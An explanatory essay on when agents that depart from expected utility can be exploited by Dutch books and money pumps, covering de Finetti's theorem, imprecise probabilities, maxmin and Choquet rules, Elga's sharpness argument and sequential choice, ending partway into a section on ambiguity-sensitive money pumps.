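# When is an agent that does not maximise expected utility too easily exploited by Dutch books?

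## Dutch books, money pumps and expected utility

A Dutch book is a set of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that together lose the agent money in every possible outcome. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 used Dutch books to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Decision theorists later developed a similar argument about preferences, called the money pump. Its defenders conclude that an agent should value uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average of the values of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, because an agent that uses any other rule can be exploited. How worrying that is depends on how easy the exploitation would be. All these arguments involve an agent, whose valuations are being tested, and an exploiter, who designs the trades.

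### Bets, prices and a first Dutch book

The simplest trade is a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. The agent's price for the ticket is the amount at which it is equally willing to buy or sell. More generally, a bet has a stake S, which the buyer receives if the event happens, and a price qS, which the buyer pays either way. The ratio of price to stake, q, is called the betting quotient, and in Dutch book arguments it represents the agent's degree of belief in the event.

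Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow for $0.60, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain for the same price. An exploiter sells the agent both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If the agent had priced both tickets at $0.40, the exploiter would have bought them instead, and the agent would have collected $0.80 and owed $1. The agent avoids both kinds of sure loss only if its two prices add up to $1.

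The loss need not be the same in every outcome. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019). Joachim is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He will therefore pay £50 for a £100 bet on the first claim and sell a £100 bet on the second for £40. If Sarah is both, or if she is not an astrophysicist, he loses £10. If she is an astrophysicist but not an activist, he loses £110. His sure loss, the least he can lose in any outcome, is £10.

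### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

An agent's prices are coherent when they are consistent with at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For tickets that pay $1 if an event occurs, this means that no ticket has a negative price, a ticket on a certain event costs $1, and a ticket that pays if either of two incompatible events occurs costs as much as separate tickets on each. De Finetti proved that if an agent's prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices gives the agent a sure loss.

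The proof shows how to exploit the agent. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* sketches it rule by rule, and the addition rule illustrates the method. Suppose the agent prices tickets on two incompatible events at p and q, and a ticket on "one or the other" at r, with r greater than p + q. The exploiter sells the agent the combined ticket and buys the two separate ones from it. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the agent loses r − (p + q). If r is smaller than p + q, the exploiter reverses every trade.

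John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that coherent quotients admit no Dutch book, at least among finite sets of bets. Under a probability distribution that matches the prices, every bet at its stated price has an expected gain of zero, on either side and at any stake, so any finite collection of these bets does too. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists. Hájek insists that the Dutch book argument is worthless without this converse. He observes that people who break any given rule will eventually die, but that this is no reason to obey the rule, since people who obey it die too.

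Both results concern an artificial market, which Armendt (1993) describes in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*. The agent announces its betting quotients and commits itself to bets at those rates for stakes of any size. The exploiter knows the quotients but knows nothing about the world that the agent does not. Every Dutch book against Joachim requires him to sell a bet on Sarah's being an astrophysicist, so he would be safe if his 30% confidence led him only to buy such bets. Armendt notes that the exploiter needs the freedom to choose the stake mainly to magnify small errors. That freedom affects whether a book is worth making more than whether one exists.

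Dutch book arguments also assume what Hájek calls the package principle, that an agent values a collection of bets at the sum of what it would pay for each alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a counterexample. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both together.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

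An agent's prices depend on its beliefs and also on how it turns beliefs into values. A valuation rule is the function that does this: it assigns a single value to an uncertain prospect. Under expected utility, each final outcome o has a utility u(o), a prospect X gives that outcome probability p(o), and the value of the prospect is

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

summed over all possible outcomes. The agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher value. Utility need not rise in proportion to money, so an agent can dislike financial risk and still maximise expected utility.

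In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses four axioms that together entail expected utility theory for prospects with finitely many outcomes. Completeness requires the agent to be able to rank any two prospects. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. Continuity, roughly, rules out prospects so good or so bad that nothing could outweigh even a small probability of them. Independence, the axiom that rival valuation rules most often violate, requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and some third prospect Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise.

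In Gustafsson's example of a violation, an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options. No utility function fits these preferences because, if we set the utility of nothing at zero, the first preference requires u($1 million) to be more than half of u($3 million), and the second requires it to be less.

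This agent's beliefs can be perfectly coherent, and de Finetti's theorem counts against it only if its valuation rule also leads it to quote incoherent prices. Likewise, incoherent beliefs do not determine an agent's trades without a rule for valuing bets. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew 2018) discusses an objection of this kind from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Suppose Cináed is 60% confident of rain and 20% confident of no rain. By the usual Dutch book premise, he must be willing to sell a £100 bet on rain for £65, since that is more than 60% of the stake. But if he computes the expected utility of selling with his actual beliefs, he gets 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8, and he declines.

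### Money pumps and dominated options

A money pump is a sequence of choices by which an agent gives up, for no gain, something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson retells the original example, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the salary is much higher, so he pays the dean $20 to switch. He pays another $20 to switch to an associate professorship at $5,500, which he prefers because it has more prestige for slightly less money. He prefers the full professorship to that for the same reason, and pays a third $20 to return to it. He now has the original offer but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

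Gustafsson counts Dutch books as money pumps for beliefs, but the two are worth distinguishing. A Dutch book tests the prices an agent puts on bets, and the exploiter can place all the bets at once. The dean's scheme involves no uncertainty. It works on preferences, through the order of the offers, and a candidate who foresaw the third offer might refuse the second. Gustafsson therefore requires a convincing money pump to work on an agent that knows the whole set-up in advance. He also bars the exploiter from using information the agent lacks, since an agent can lose to somebody better informed without being irrational.

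A third notion is dominance. One option dominates another when it leaves the agent better off in every possible outcome. For example, buying neither rain ticket dominates buying both. In *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument*, Pettigrew argues that choosing a dominated option is irrational because another available option was certain to serve the agent better. It doesn't follow that it is irrational to have beliefs or preferences that would lead to such a choice if someone offered the right trades. Those attitudes might do very well in the decisions the agent actually faces, and the alternatives might have drawbacks too. Hájek makes a similar point: a sure loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

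Another of Pettigrew's cases, from *'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, shows how unlikely a Dutch book can be to succeed. An agent divides the possibilities into 1,000 exclusive events, one of which must happen, and gives each a degree of belief of 1/1,001. To guarantee a profit, the exploiter must buy 1,000 bets from the agent, one on each event, each paying $1 if its event happens. The agent's sure loss is then about a tenth of a cent. If each belief independently has a 99% chance of producing the matching trade, all 1,000 trades go through about once in 23,000 attempts.

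Pettigrew's own remedy is to score degrees of belief by how well the choices they produce turn out, on average, over the decisions the agent is likely to face. If those decisions are varied enough, a theorem by Predd and colleagues (2009) applies: for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set scores higher however the world turns out, and no coherent set can be outscored in this way. This seems a better argument than pointing out that the agent can be exploited, because it shows that a better alternative exists. But the scoring assumes that the agent maximises expected utility in each decision, and Pettigrew leaves open whether anything similar works for preferences. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether an agent with coherent beliefs may value options in some other way.

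### Why a merely possible loss counts against an agent

Ramsey's remark about a "cunning bettor" supports reading the loss in a Dutch book as a symptom of inconsistency. He wrote that an agent with incoherent beliefs would let its choice depend on the form in which the options were offered. Armendt calls the underlying fault divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving the same thing two different valuations at the same time. For example, the two rain tickets together guarantee a dollar, but the agent values that dollar at $1.20 as a pair of tickets and at $1.00 as a banknote. Read literally, as a warning about losing money, a Dutch book is weak, because most people never meet an exploiter and anyone who does can decline to bet.

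This reading does not require any exploiters to exist, but it does require the package principle. Suppose an agent prices each rain ticket at $0.60 when it holds nothing else, but would pay only $1 for the pair. It has a single valuation of the pair, and it contradicts itself only if it is required to value the pair at the sum of the separate prices. Armendt defends the principle's place in the argument, but grants that an inconsistency may be minor and that other considerations may outweigh it.

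Hájek has raised a further objection, which he calls the "Czech Book Argument" and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Incoherent prices also allow sure gains. If somebody buys both rain tickets from the agent at $0.60 each, the agent collects $1.20 and pays out $1, for a sure gain of $0.20. If a possible sure loss is a reason to be coherent, a possible sure gain looks like an equally good reason not to be. Hájek replies by changing the premise so that the agent accepts bets at prices better than its own as well as at exactly its own price. Coherent agents then have sure gains available too, since one that values each rain ticket at $0.50 will buy both at $0.40. Only the incoherent agent will accept a sure loss, so the symmetry disappears. This rescues the theoretical argument, but it doesn't show whether the people an incoherent agent trades with will be exploiters or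 benefactors.

### Questions for judging exploitability

In the basic sense, an agent is either exploitable or not, and it counts as exploitable even if it can be made to lose only a tenth of a cent. Whether it is too easily exploited depends on several other factors.

- Which trades does the agent accept? A stated price settles this only if the agent will both buy and sell at it, and only if it judges each bet alone instead of asking what it would hold in total.
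- How large is the loss? The rain agent loses $0.20 on an outlay of $1.20. Since an exploiter can multiply the stakes, a figure in dollars means little until someone divides it by a measure of the amount staked.
- What must the exploiter know and compute? Against the rain agent, two prices and one addition are enough. A book against someone who doubts a complicated logical truth may require the exploiter to know that truth, as Kennedy and Chihara pointed out in 1979.
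- How long may the trading go on? The rain tickets cost the agent $0.20 once, while the dean can collect $60 a lap for as long as the candidate's preferences and savings hold out.
- Is anyone placed to do it? There has to be an exploiter who wants the money and can offer the right trades, and an agent that cannot, or does not, walk away.

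## Which bets the agent accepts, and when they add up to a sure loss

An agent's valuation rule does not by itself determine which trades it accepts. Two agents with the same rule can respond differently to the same offers if one judges each bet by itself and the other judges all the bets it would hold after accepting. Under many alternatives to expected utility, an agent's buying price for a bet is also well below its selling price, so there may be no single price at which an exploiter can get the agent to take either side.

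Most of the examples use the same urn of red and black balls. Somebody will draw one ball, and the agent knows only that the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6. A red ticket pays $1 if the ball is red and a black ticket pays $1 if it is black, so the pair always pays $1. Unless stated otherwise, the agent's utility is proportional to money, which is a reasonable approximation for stakes this small.

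### Valuation rules and the prices they produce

An agent that cannot settle on one probability for red can work with a set of probability distributions instead. The lower expectation of a gamble f is its smallest expected value over the set, and the upper expectation is the largest:

L(f) = min Σ p(s) · f(s) and U(f) = max Σ p(s) · f(s),

where f(s) is the agent's net gain in state s and p ranges over the set. Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, values every gamble at its lower expectation. A maxmin agent that buys a red ticket at price q gets a value of 0.4 − q, so it will pay up to $0.40. When it sells one, the worst distribution is the one that makes red most likely. The value is then q − 0.6, so it sells for no less than $0.60. The same two prices apply to black, and between them the agent does not trade.

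De Finetti assumed that somebody who won't buy a bet at a given price must be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C.A.B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a theory of statistical inference on separate buying and selling prices. In this theory, the lower expectation is the most the agent would pay for a gamble, and the upper expectation is the least it would accept to sell it.

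The Choquet expectation starts from event weights instead of a set of distributions. A weight function W gives 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and never more to an event than to a larger event that includes it. The weights of red and black need not add up to 1. To value a gamble, list its outcomes from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ, and let Aᵢ be the event that the agent gets xᵢ or better. Then

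C(f) = Σ xᵢ · [W(Aᵢ) − W(Aᵢ₋₁)], with W(A₀) = 0.

If red and black each have a weight of 0.4, the Choquet expectation of a gamble that pays x on one colour and a smaller amount y on the other is 0.4x + 0.6y. The maxmin agent gives the gamble the same value, because its worst distribution puts 0.4 on the colour that pays more. The two rules agree whenever the weights are convex, meaning that W(A or B) + W(A and B) is at least W(A) + W(B). A Choquet expectation with non-convex weights is not a maxmin rule, and some sets of distributions give maxmin values that no event weights can reproduce. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, classes convex weights as a special kind of lower probability and gives examples of common types of uncertainty that convex weights cannot represent.

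Risk-weighted utility, which economists call rank-dependent utility, applies the same idea when the probabilities are known. The agent takes the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome and transforms it with an increasing function r, where r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1:

R(f) = Σ u(xᵢ) · [r(P(Aᵢ)) − r(P(Aᵢ₋₁))].

If the agent knows that the chance of red is exactly 0.5 and r(p) = p², it pays at most $0.25 for a red ticket and sells one for no less than $0.75. The rule also produces the preferences in Gustafsson's example, which no utility function fits, if r(p) = 0.6p for every p below 1 and utility is measured in millions of dollars. The certain $1 million is then worth 1 and the even chance of $3 million is worth 0.9, while the one-in-three chance of $3 million is worth 0.6 and the two-in-three chance of $1 million is worth 0.4.

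A bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore its geometric mean, maximises expected utility, because the logarithm is a utility function. Yet this bettor also has different buying and selling prices. With $10 and an even chance of red, it buys a $1 ticket on red for up to about $0.488 and sells one for at least about $0.512. With $1,000 the gap shrinks to about $0.00025, whereas the maxmin agent's gap stays at $0.20 however rich it is. A gap between buying and selling prices is therefore evidence against ordinary expected utility only if it persists when the stakes are tiny compared with the agent's wealth.

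The maxmin agent is ambiguity-averse, meaning that it prefers bets with known chances to bets with unknown chances, whichever side of the bet is on offer. It would pay $0.50 for a ticket on a fair coin but only $0.40 for a ticket on either colour, although the two colours cannot both be less likely than heads. Daniel Ellsberg made such choices famous in 1961, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes them as a robust but not universal experimental finding. An ambiguity-seeking agent prefers bets with unknown chances. If it uses the Choquet expectation with a weight of 0.6 on each colour, it values every gamble here at its upper expectation.

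The table compares the four agents when they judge each bet by itself.

| Agent | Buys a red ticket at up to | Sells one at no less than | Red and black on sale at $0.45 each | Red and black on sale at $0.60 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, chance of red 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.50 | buys both, gains $0.10 | buys neither |
| Maxmin | $0.40 | $0.60 | buys neither | buys neither |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p², chance of red 0.5 | $0.25 | $0.75 | buys neither | buys neither |
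| Ambiguity-seeking | $0.60 | $0.40 | buys both, gains $0.10 | buys both, loses $0.20 |

### Judging each bet separately

Under separate evaluation, an agent accepts a bet f whenever V(f) is at least zero, where V is its valuation rule, regardless of what else it holds. This exposes the ambiguity-seeking agent to a sure loss of $0.20. The maxmin agent is safe because its values are superadditive:

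V(f + g) ≥ V(f) + V(g).

When the agent values two bets separately, it can assume the worst case for each, which is a 0.4 chance of red for the red ticket and a 0.6 chance of red for the black one. When it values them together, it has to use one distribution for both, and no single distribution is the worst case for both tickets.

The proof of safety is short. Suppose the agent accepts bets f₁, …, fₙ, so that each has a value of at least zero. By superadditivity,

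V(f₁ + … + fₙ) ≥ V(f₁) + … + V(fₙ) ≥ 0.

A gamble's lower expectation is never more than its best payoff, so a total that lost money in every state would have a negative value. The total is therefore not a sure loss. The argument uses only superadditivity and the fact that sure losses have negative values, so it also covers the Choquet expectation with convex weights and risk-weighted utility with a convex r, such as r(p) = p².

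It does not cover people who overweight small probabilities. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, give the example of someone playing roulette on a wheel with 37 numbers, where a $1 bet on the right number returns $36. A player who gives each number a weight just above 1/36, when its true chance is 1/37, likes each bet. If he makes all 37, he spends $37 and gets back $36. Diecidue and Wakker suggest that the first bet appeals to him because it makes winning $35 possible, and that later bets add less because he already has that hope.

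Evaluating bets separately can also lead an agent that maximises expected utility to a sure loss. Suppose an agent has $2, thinks red and black equally likely, and has a utility equal to the square of its wealth. If it buys a ticket for $0.55 that pays $1 on red, its expected utility is ½ · 2.45² + ½ · 1.45², or about 4.05, which is more than its current utility of 4. If it then judges a black ticket at the same price as though it had not bought the red one, it buys that too and ends up with $1.90 for certain. Its probabilities are coherent and it maximises expected utility for each bet, so the loss comes entirely from ignoring the first purchase when considering the second.

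For Walley, the weakest sensible requirement on buying prices is that they avoid sure loss, meaning that no combination of purchases at those prices loses money in every state. Prices meet this requirement exactly when at least one probability distribution gives every gamble an expected value no lower than its price. In the urn, the buying prices for red and black must therefore add up to no more than $1. Walley's stricter requirement also rules out stating a maximum price for a gamble that is lower than the agent's other prices imply. An agent that pays up to $0.40 for either colour but says it would pay at most $0.70 for the pair avoids sure loss but fails the stricter requirement, because it would spend $0.80 on the pair by buying the tickets separately.

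According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the stricter requirement has three parts. A gamble's buying price must be at least its worst payoff, the price of two gambles together must be at least the sum of their separate prices, and prices must rise in proportion to the stake. Prices meet all three conditions if and only if there is a set of probability distributions such that each gamble's price is its lowest expected payoff over that set. This result is the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for agents that state a buying price without promising to sell at it.

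### Mistaking a buying price for a selling price

The maxmin agent will pay $0.40 for a ticket on either colour, but it has not agreed to sell one for less than $0.60. An exploiter who assumes that it will also sell at $0.40 would wrongly expect to make a Dutch book by buying both tickets for $0.80 and collecting $1.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Seamus Bradley, 2012) gives a larger example. An urn contains 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. An extremely cautious agent pays up to $0.30 for a red ticket and nothing for a yellow or a blue one. Under an assumption Bradley calls complementarity, an agent unwilling to take one side of a bet must be willing to take the other. The agent then has to pay $0.60 for a ticket against red and $0.90 each for tickets against yellow and against blue. Exactly two of the three tickets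 will pay $1 each, so the agent spends $2.40, gets back $2, and loses $0.40.

Bradley rejects complementarity because an agent may refuse to bet on yellow for either of two reasons. The evidence may point against yellow, in which case betting against it makes sense, or there may be too little evidence to bet either way. He concedes that an agent forced to take one side of every bet would have to obey the probability axioms or face a Dutch book, but he thinks forced bets reveal little about belief. An agent forced to bet only at quotients of 0 or 1 could avoid a Dutch book only by treating every claim as certainly true or certainly false, yet nobody would conclude that it ought to be certain about everything.

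This seems right about belief, but being forced to bet still matters for exploitability. Suppose an urn contains three colours in completely unknown proportions, and a ticket on each colour pays $1 if that colour is drawn. A maxmin agent that must either buy or sell each ticket at price q compares a worst case of −q for buying with q − 1 for selling, so it buys at any price up to $0.50. If it judges the tickets separately, an exploiter can sell it all three for $1.50, though together they pay only $1. If the agent were free to refuse, it would turn down each ticket at $0.50, because refusing loses nothing.

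### Judging the whole position

Under whole-position evaluation, an agent accepts a bet only if it values its total holdings with the bet at least as highly as its current holdings. Suppose the ambiguity-seeking agent has bought a red ticket for $0.60. It stands to gain $0.40 or lose $0.60, and it values this position at 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0. Buying the black ticket for $0.60 as well would guarantee a loss of $0.20, so it declines.

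The reason is general. Let S₀ be the status quo and Sₖ the agent's total position after it accepts its k-th bet. Each acceptance requires V(Sₖ) ≥ V(Sₖ₋₁), and so

V(Sₙ) ≥ V(Sₙ₋₁) ≥ … ≥ V(S₀).

If the rule ranks every sure loss below the status quo, Sₙ cannot be a sure loss. The proof does not depend on superadditivity or even on coherent beliefs. The agent in the original rain example, whose tickets on rain and no rain cost $0.60 each, would be safe from a sure loss if it valued its total position this way.

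Alexander Pruss (2019) compared several ways for an agent with incoherent degrees of belief to bet. If the agent multiplies each prize by its degree of belief in the event and adds up the results, any incoherence exposes it to a Dutch book. If it instead applies a Choquet-type integral to its combined position, no Dutch book exists as long as it never believes a claim less strongly than another claim that entails it. Pruss also noted that adding a risk function of the kind in risk-weighted utility leaves the agent just as safe. He developed the approach in *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences* (2021).

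The guarantee rules out a sure loss compared with where the agent started. An agent that is already ahead may still give away its winnings, depending on the rule it uses to value wagers. One rule that allows this multiplies each distinct payoff by the agent's degree of belief that it will get exactly that payoff. A comment below a blog post by Pruss (2020) describes an agent that is 20% confident of a, 20% confident of b, and certain that one of them is true. This agent values a wager that pays $1 on a and $0.90 on b at 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.90 = $0.38, and a certain $0.50 at $0.50. If it holds the wager, it will swap it for the $0.50, which is at least $0.40 less than the wager would have paid. To prevent this, the rule must rank every dominated position below the one that dominates it, as the Choquet expectation does.

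When the agent evaluates its whole position, the price it will pay for a ticket also depends on the order of the offers. The maxmin agent pays at most $0.40 for a black ticket when it holds nothing. After buying a red ticket for $0.40, it will pay up to $0.60 for the black one, because holding both removes its risk. An exploiter can charge it at most $1.00 for the pair this way. The chain of inequalities requires the same V throughout, so it can fail if the agent learns something between offers and its preferences change.

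### Schick's objection and the role of hedging

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected to the package principle, the assumption that an agent must add up the separate values of its bets. Armendt notes that Henry Kyburg had raised the same point in 1978. In an extreme example from *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, an agent has already placed a large bet that she will buy no more bets today, so she may reasonably refuse any further bet, however good it would be on its own.

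The obvious cases of this kind involve large stakes or special circumstances, and Diecidue and Wakker defend adding up values when stakes are moderate, because one more gamble hardly changes the agent's needs. But that defence is about wealth. The maxmin agent values a red ticket and a black ticket together at more than the sum of their separate values because they hedge each other. Even when the stakes are small, holding both removes the uncertainty that made each unattractive.

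Diecidue and Wakker define a Dutch book without reference to an exploiter. For them, a book is a list of preferences, f₁ over g₁, f₂ over g₂ and so on, such that the f's together pay less than the g's in every state. The maxmin agent's preferences form a book by this definition. It prefers a certain $0.45 to a red ticket, which it values at $0.40, and it also prefers a certain $0.45 to a black ticket. The two sums it prefers total $0.90, while the two tickets together pay a certain $1.

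So whether separate evaluation is safe depends on what the agent evaluates. Suppose it already owns both tickets and an exploiter offers $0.45 for each. If it compares each ticket with the cash as though it owned nothing else, it sells both and loses $0.10. If it values each trade as a change, it refuses, because it won't sell a ticket for less than $0.60. The superadditivity proof applies only to an agent that values trades as changes.

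Suppose an agent can rank all gambles and has a fair price for each, meaning a sure amount of money that it likes equally well. It then avoids every book in Diecidue and Wakker's sense if and only if it maximises expected value under some probability distribution. They then weaken the requirement so that it rules out only comonotonic books. Two gambles are comonotonic if there is no pair of states in which one gamble pays more in the first state and the other pays more in the second. For example, a $1 red ticket and a $5 red ticket are comonotonic, and a fixed sum of money is comonotonic with every gamble. A red ticket and a black ticket are not comonotonic, because one pays when the other does not. Diecidue and Wakker prove that an agent of this kind avoids all comonotonic books if and only if it maximises a Choquet expectation, which is the rank-dependent model for cases where no probabilities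 are given, with utility proportional to money.

Comonotonic gambles rank the states in the same order, so the Choquet formula gives each state the same weight in all of them. Within such a group the formula is an ordinary expectation, so an agent that follows it avoids Dutch books. Conversely, an agent that avoids comonotonic Dutch books must follow the Choquet formula, because any gamble can be split into comonotonic pieces, which the agent must value additively. For example, a gamble that pays $5 on red and $2 on black is a certain $2 plus three $1 tickets on red, so it is worth 2 + 3W(red).

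Every book against a Choquet agent must include gambles that offset one another. Knowing this helps an exploiter find a book, but it does not separate reasonable agents from foolish ones. The roulette player's bets offset one another just as the cautious agent's tickets do, and Diecidue and Wakker consider the roulette player irrational. They also regard the rank-dependent model mainly as a description of how people behave, so their theorem only weakly supports the view that such an agent is rational.

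Whether an agent departs from expected utility can depend on how its outcomes are described. AIXI is a mathematical model of an idealised learning agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. Some of these hypotheses stop making predictions, so the agent's probabilities for what happens next can add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes treating the missing probability as ignorance and using a Choquet expectation. This makes AIXI a maxmin agent, which picks the option with the highest worst-case expected utility over all the ways of assigning the missing probability. The paper also proves that the Choquet expectation equals an ordinary expected utility on a larger set of outcomes, which includes histories that break off early and gives each one the utility of its worst possible continuation.

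The same construction works for the urn. Weights of 0.4 on red and 0.4 on black leave 0.2, which can be treated as the probability of a third outcome, "unresolved", in which any holding pays the least it could have paid. A red or black ticket on its own pays nothing if the outcome is unresolved, so each is worth $0.40, as before. The pair pays $1 in every outcome, so it is worth $1. Described this way, the agent maximises expected utility, but it accepts and refuses exactly the same bets as before. An exploiter therefore learns little from being told that an agent maximises expected utility, unless they also know what the outcomes are. Wyeth and Hutter add that viewing the missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst.

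### Elga's argument from forgone gains

The maxmin agent's caution can make it turn down a sure gain. If somebody sells red and black tickets at $0.45 each, an agent that judges them separately values each purchase at −$0.05, so it refuses both and forgoes a certain $0.10. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) uses a case like this to argue that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities.

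In Elga's case, Bet A loses $10 if some claim H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered A and then immediately B, and that its opinion of H will not change in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. An agent with a precise probability for H wants A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so it always takes at least one. But if the agent's probabilities for H range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A could be as low as −$5 and that of B as low as −$7.50, so many rules for imprecise probabilities allow the agent to refuse both. Elga finds this plainly irrational, though he admits that he has no further argument for this.

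Elga then looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still leaves the agent some freedom over a single bet. Betting at the midpoint of the range, here 45%, rules out the double refusal. But it also makes a $100 ticket on H worth exactly $45 to the agent, who had a range because the evidence did not support any exact figure. In a 2012 erratum, Elga adds that the midpoint rule is worse than he had thought, because Sarah Moss found a case where it leads to bets that no agent with precise probabilities would make. Another proposal is that the range narrows after each choice, so that an agent that refuses A becomes at least 60% confident of H. But refusing A gives the agent no new evidence about H, just as putting on a rain poncho gives the wearer no new evidence of rain.

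A more natural suggestion is that an agent that refuses A should plan to accept B and stick to that plan. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether or not she has refused A, so he thinks rationality cannot require her to accept it in one case but not the other. He uses the same reasoning against the idea that each refusal is permissible but the sequence of two is not.

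The survey overlooked maxmin, a rule that works when the agent has foresight. Jake Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that such an agent always takes at least one of the bets. With Elga's numbers, the agent can reason backwards from the second bet. If it has taken A, adding B guarantees $5, while refusing B leaves it with a lower expectation of −$5, so it will take B. If it has refused A, B alone has a lower expectation of −$7.50, so it will refuse B and get nothing. Its first choice is therefore between $5 and $0, and it takes A. Elga's erratum accepts that maxmin escapes his argument, and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point.

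Evaluating its total holdings would not have been enough if the agent had ignored future offers. Such an agent refuses the $0.45 red ticket, so it still holds nothing when it is offered the black ticket, which it refuses for the same reason. Chandler's proof requires the agent to know that the second offer is coming, and to be certain that it will remember its first choice, keep the same beliefs about H and choose rationally.

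This reliance on future offers creates a new weakness. Suppose the maxmin agent buys the red ticket at $0.45 because it expects to buy the black one at $0.45, and the seller then raises the black ticket's price to $0.59. The agent values its position with only the red ticket at −$0.05, so it prefers to buy the black ticket too and take a certain loss of $0.04. Gustafsson's conditions for a convincing money pump would exclude this trick because the agent was misinformed about the set-up, but a real exploiter need not follow those conditions.

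The agent doesn't need to predict its own behaviour if it can choose among all the combinations of bets at once. Lingamneni (2013), in *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, reconstructs a reply along these lines that Julian Jonker made to Elga. The agent can take neither bet, only A, only B, or both. Taking neither pays $0 and taking both pays at least $5, so a maxmin agent never rejects both.

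Some other rules for imprecise probabilities allow the agent to refuse both bets, even with foresight. One is E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best according to at least one distribution in the agent's set. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that imprecise agents can choose reasonably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets, and they warn that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable.

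Even if refusing both bets is irrational, it does not make the agent exploitable, because nobody profits from the refusal. Lingamneni points out that whoever offers A and B is making a Dutch book against themselves. Forgoing $5 leaves an agent as much worse off as losing $5, but the agent can forgo it only when somebody is willing to give it away.

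## Exploitation through a sequence of choices

An agent that evaluates its whole position is no longer protected when news between offers changes how it values positions. An exploiter who foresees the change may be able to profit from it. Whether the exploiter succeeds depends on how the agent takes its own later choices into account, and the agent's rule for valuing positions does not determine this.

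### Four methods of choice

Decision theorists distinguish four methods.

- A myopic agent treats each offer as if it were the last.
- A naive agent looks at every plan still open to it, picks the one whose result it now likes best, and takes the first step. It does not ask whether it will later depart from the plan.
- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and takes those predictions as given when it chooses now. It works back from the last choice to the first, which is called backward induction.
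- A resolute agent adopts the plan it likes best at the start and carries it out, even at points where it would choose differently if it had no plan.

Whether the dean's three contracts exploit the candidate depends on how he chooses. If he is myopic, he follows his preferences from full to assistant to associate professor and back to full, paying $20 at each step. A sophisticated candidate who knows which offers are coming sees that he would accept the third, so accepting the second would return him to the full professorship $60 poorer. He therefore stops after one trade, having paid $20 for a post he prefers to the one he had.

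Gustafsson blocks this escape by changing the offers. The dean first offers to settle the full professorship at once for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship for free, and if he refuses that too, the assistant professorship. The candidate would take the assistant post at the last offer. Foreseeing that, he would take the associate post at the second. But he prefers the full professorship minus $20 to the associate post, so he pays at the first. He could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers, as a resolute candidate would.

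### Elga and Gustafsson's argument

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) argues that a scheme of this kind works against agents whose preferences contain no cycle. It first shows that an ambiguity-sensitive agent can foresee a reversal in its own preferences, and then that an exploiter can charge the agent for avoiding the reversal.

The premise about ambiguity concerns two claims, H and U, such as "the coin lands heads" and "the ball is red". The agent prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and a bet against H to a bet against U, with the same prizes throughout. An ambiguity-averse agent has these preferences when its evidence about H is clearer, and an ambiguity-seeking agent has them when its evidence about U is clearer. The premise does not involve sets of distributions or event weights, so the argument covers maxmin, the Choquet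 expectation and any future rule that produces the same pattern.

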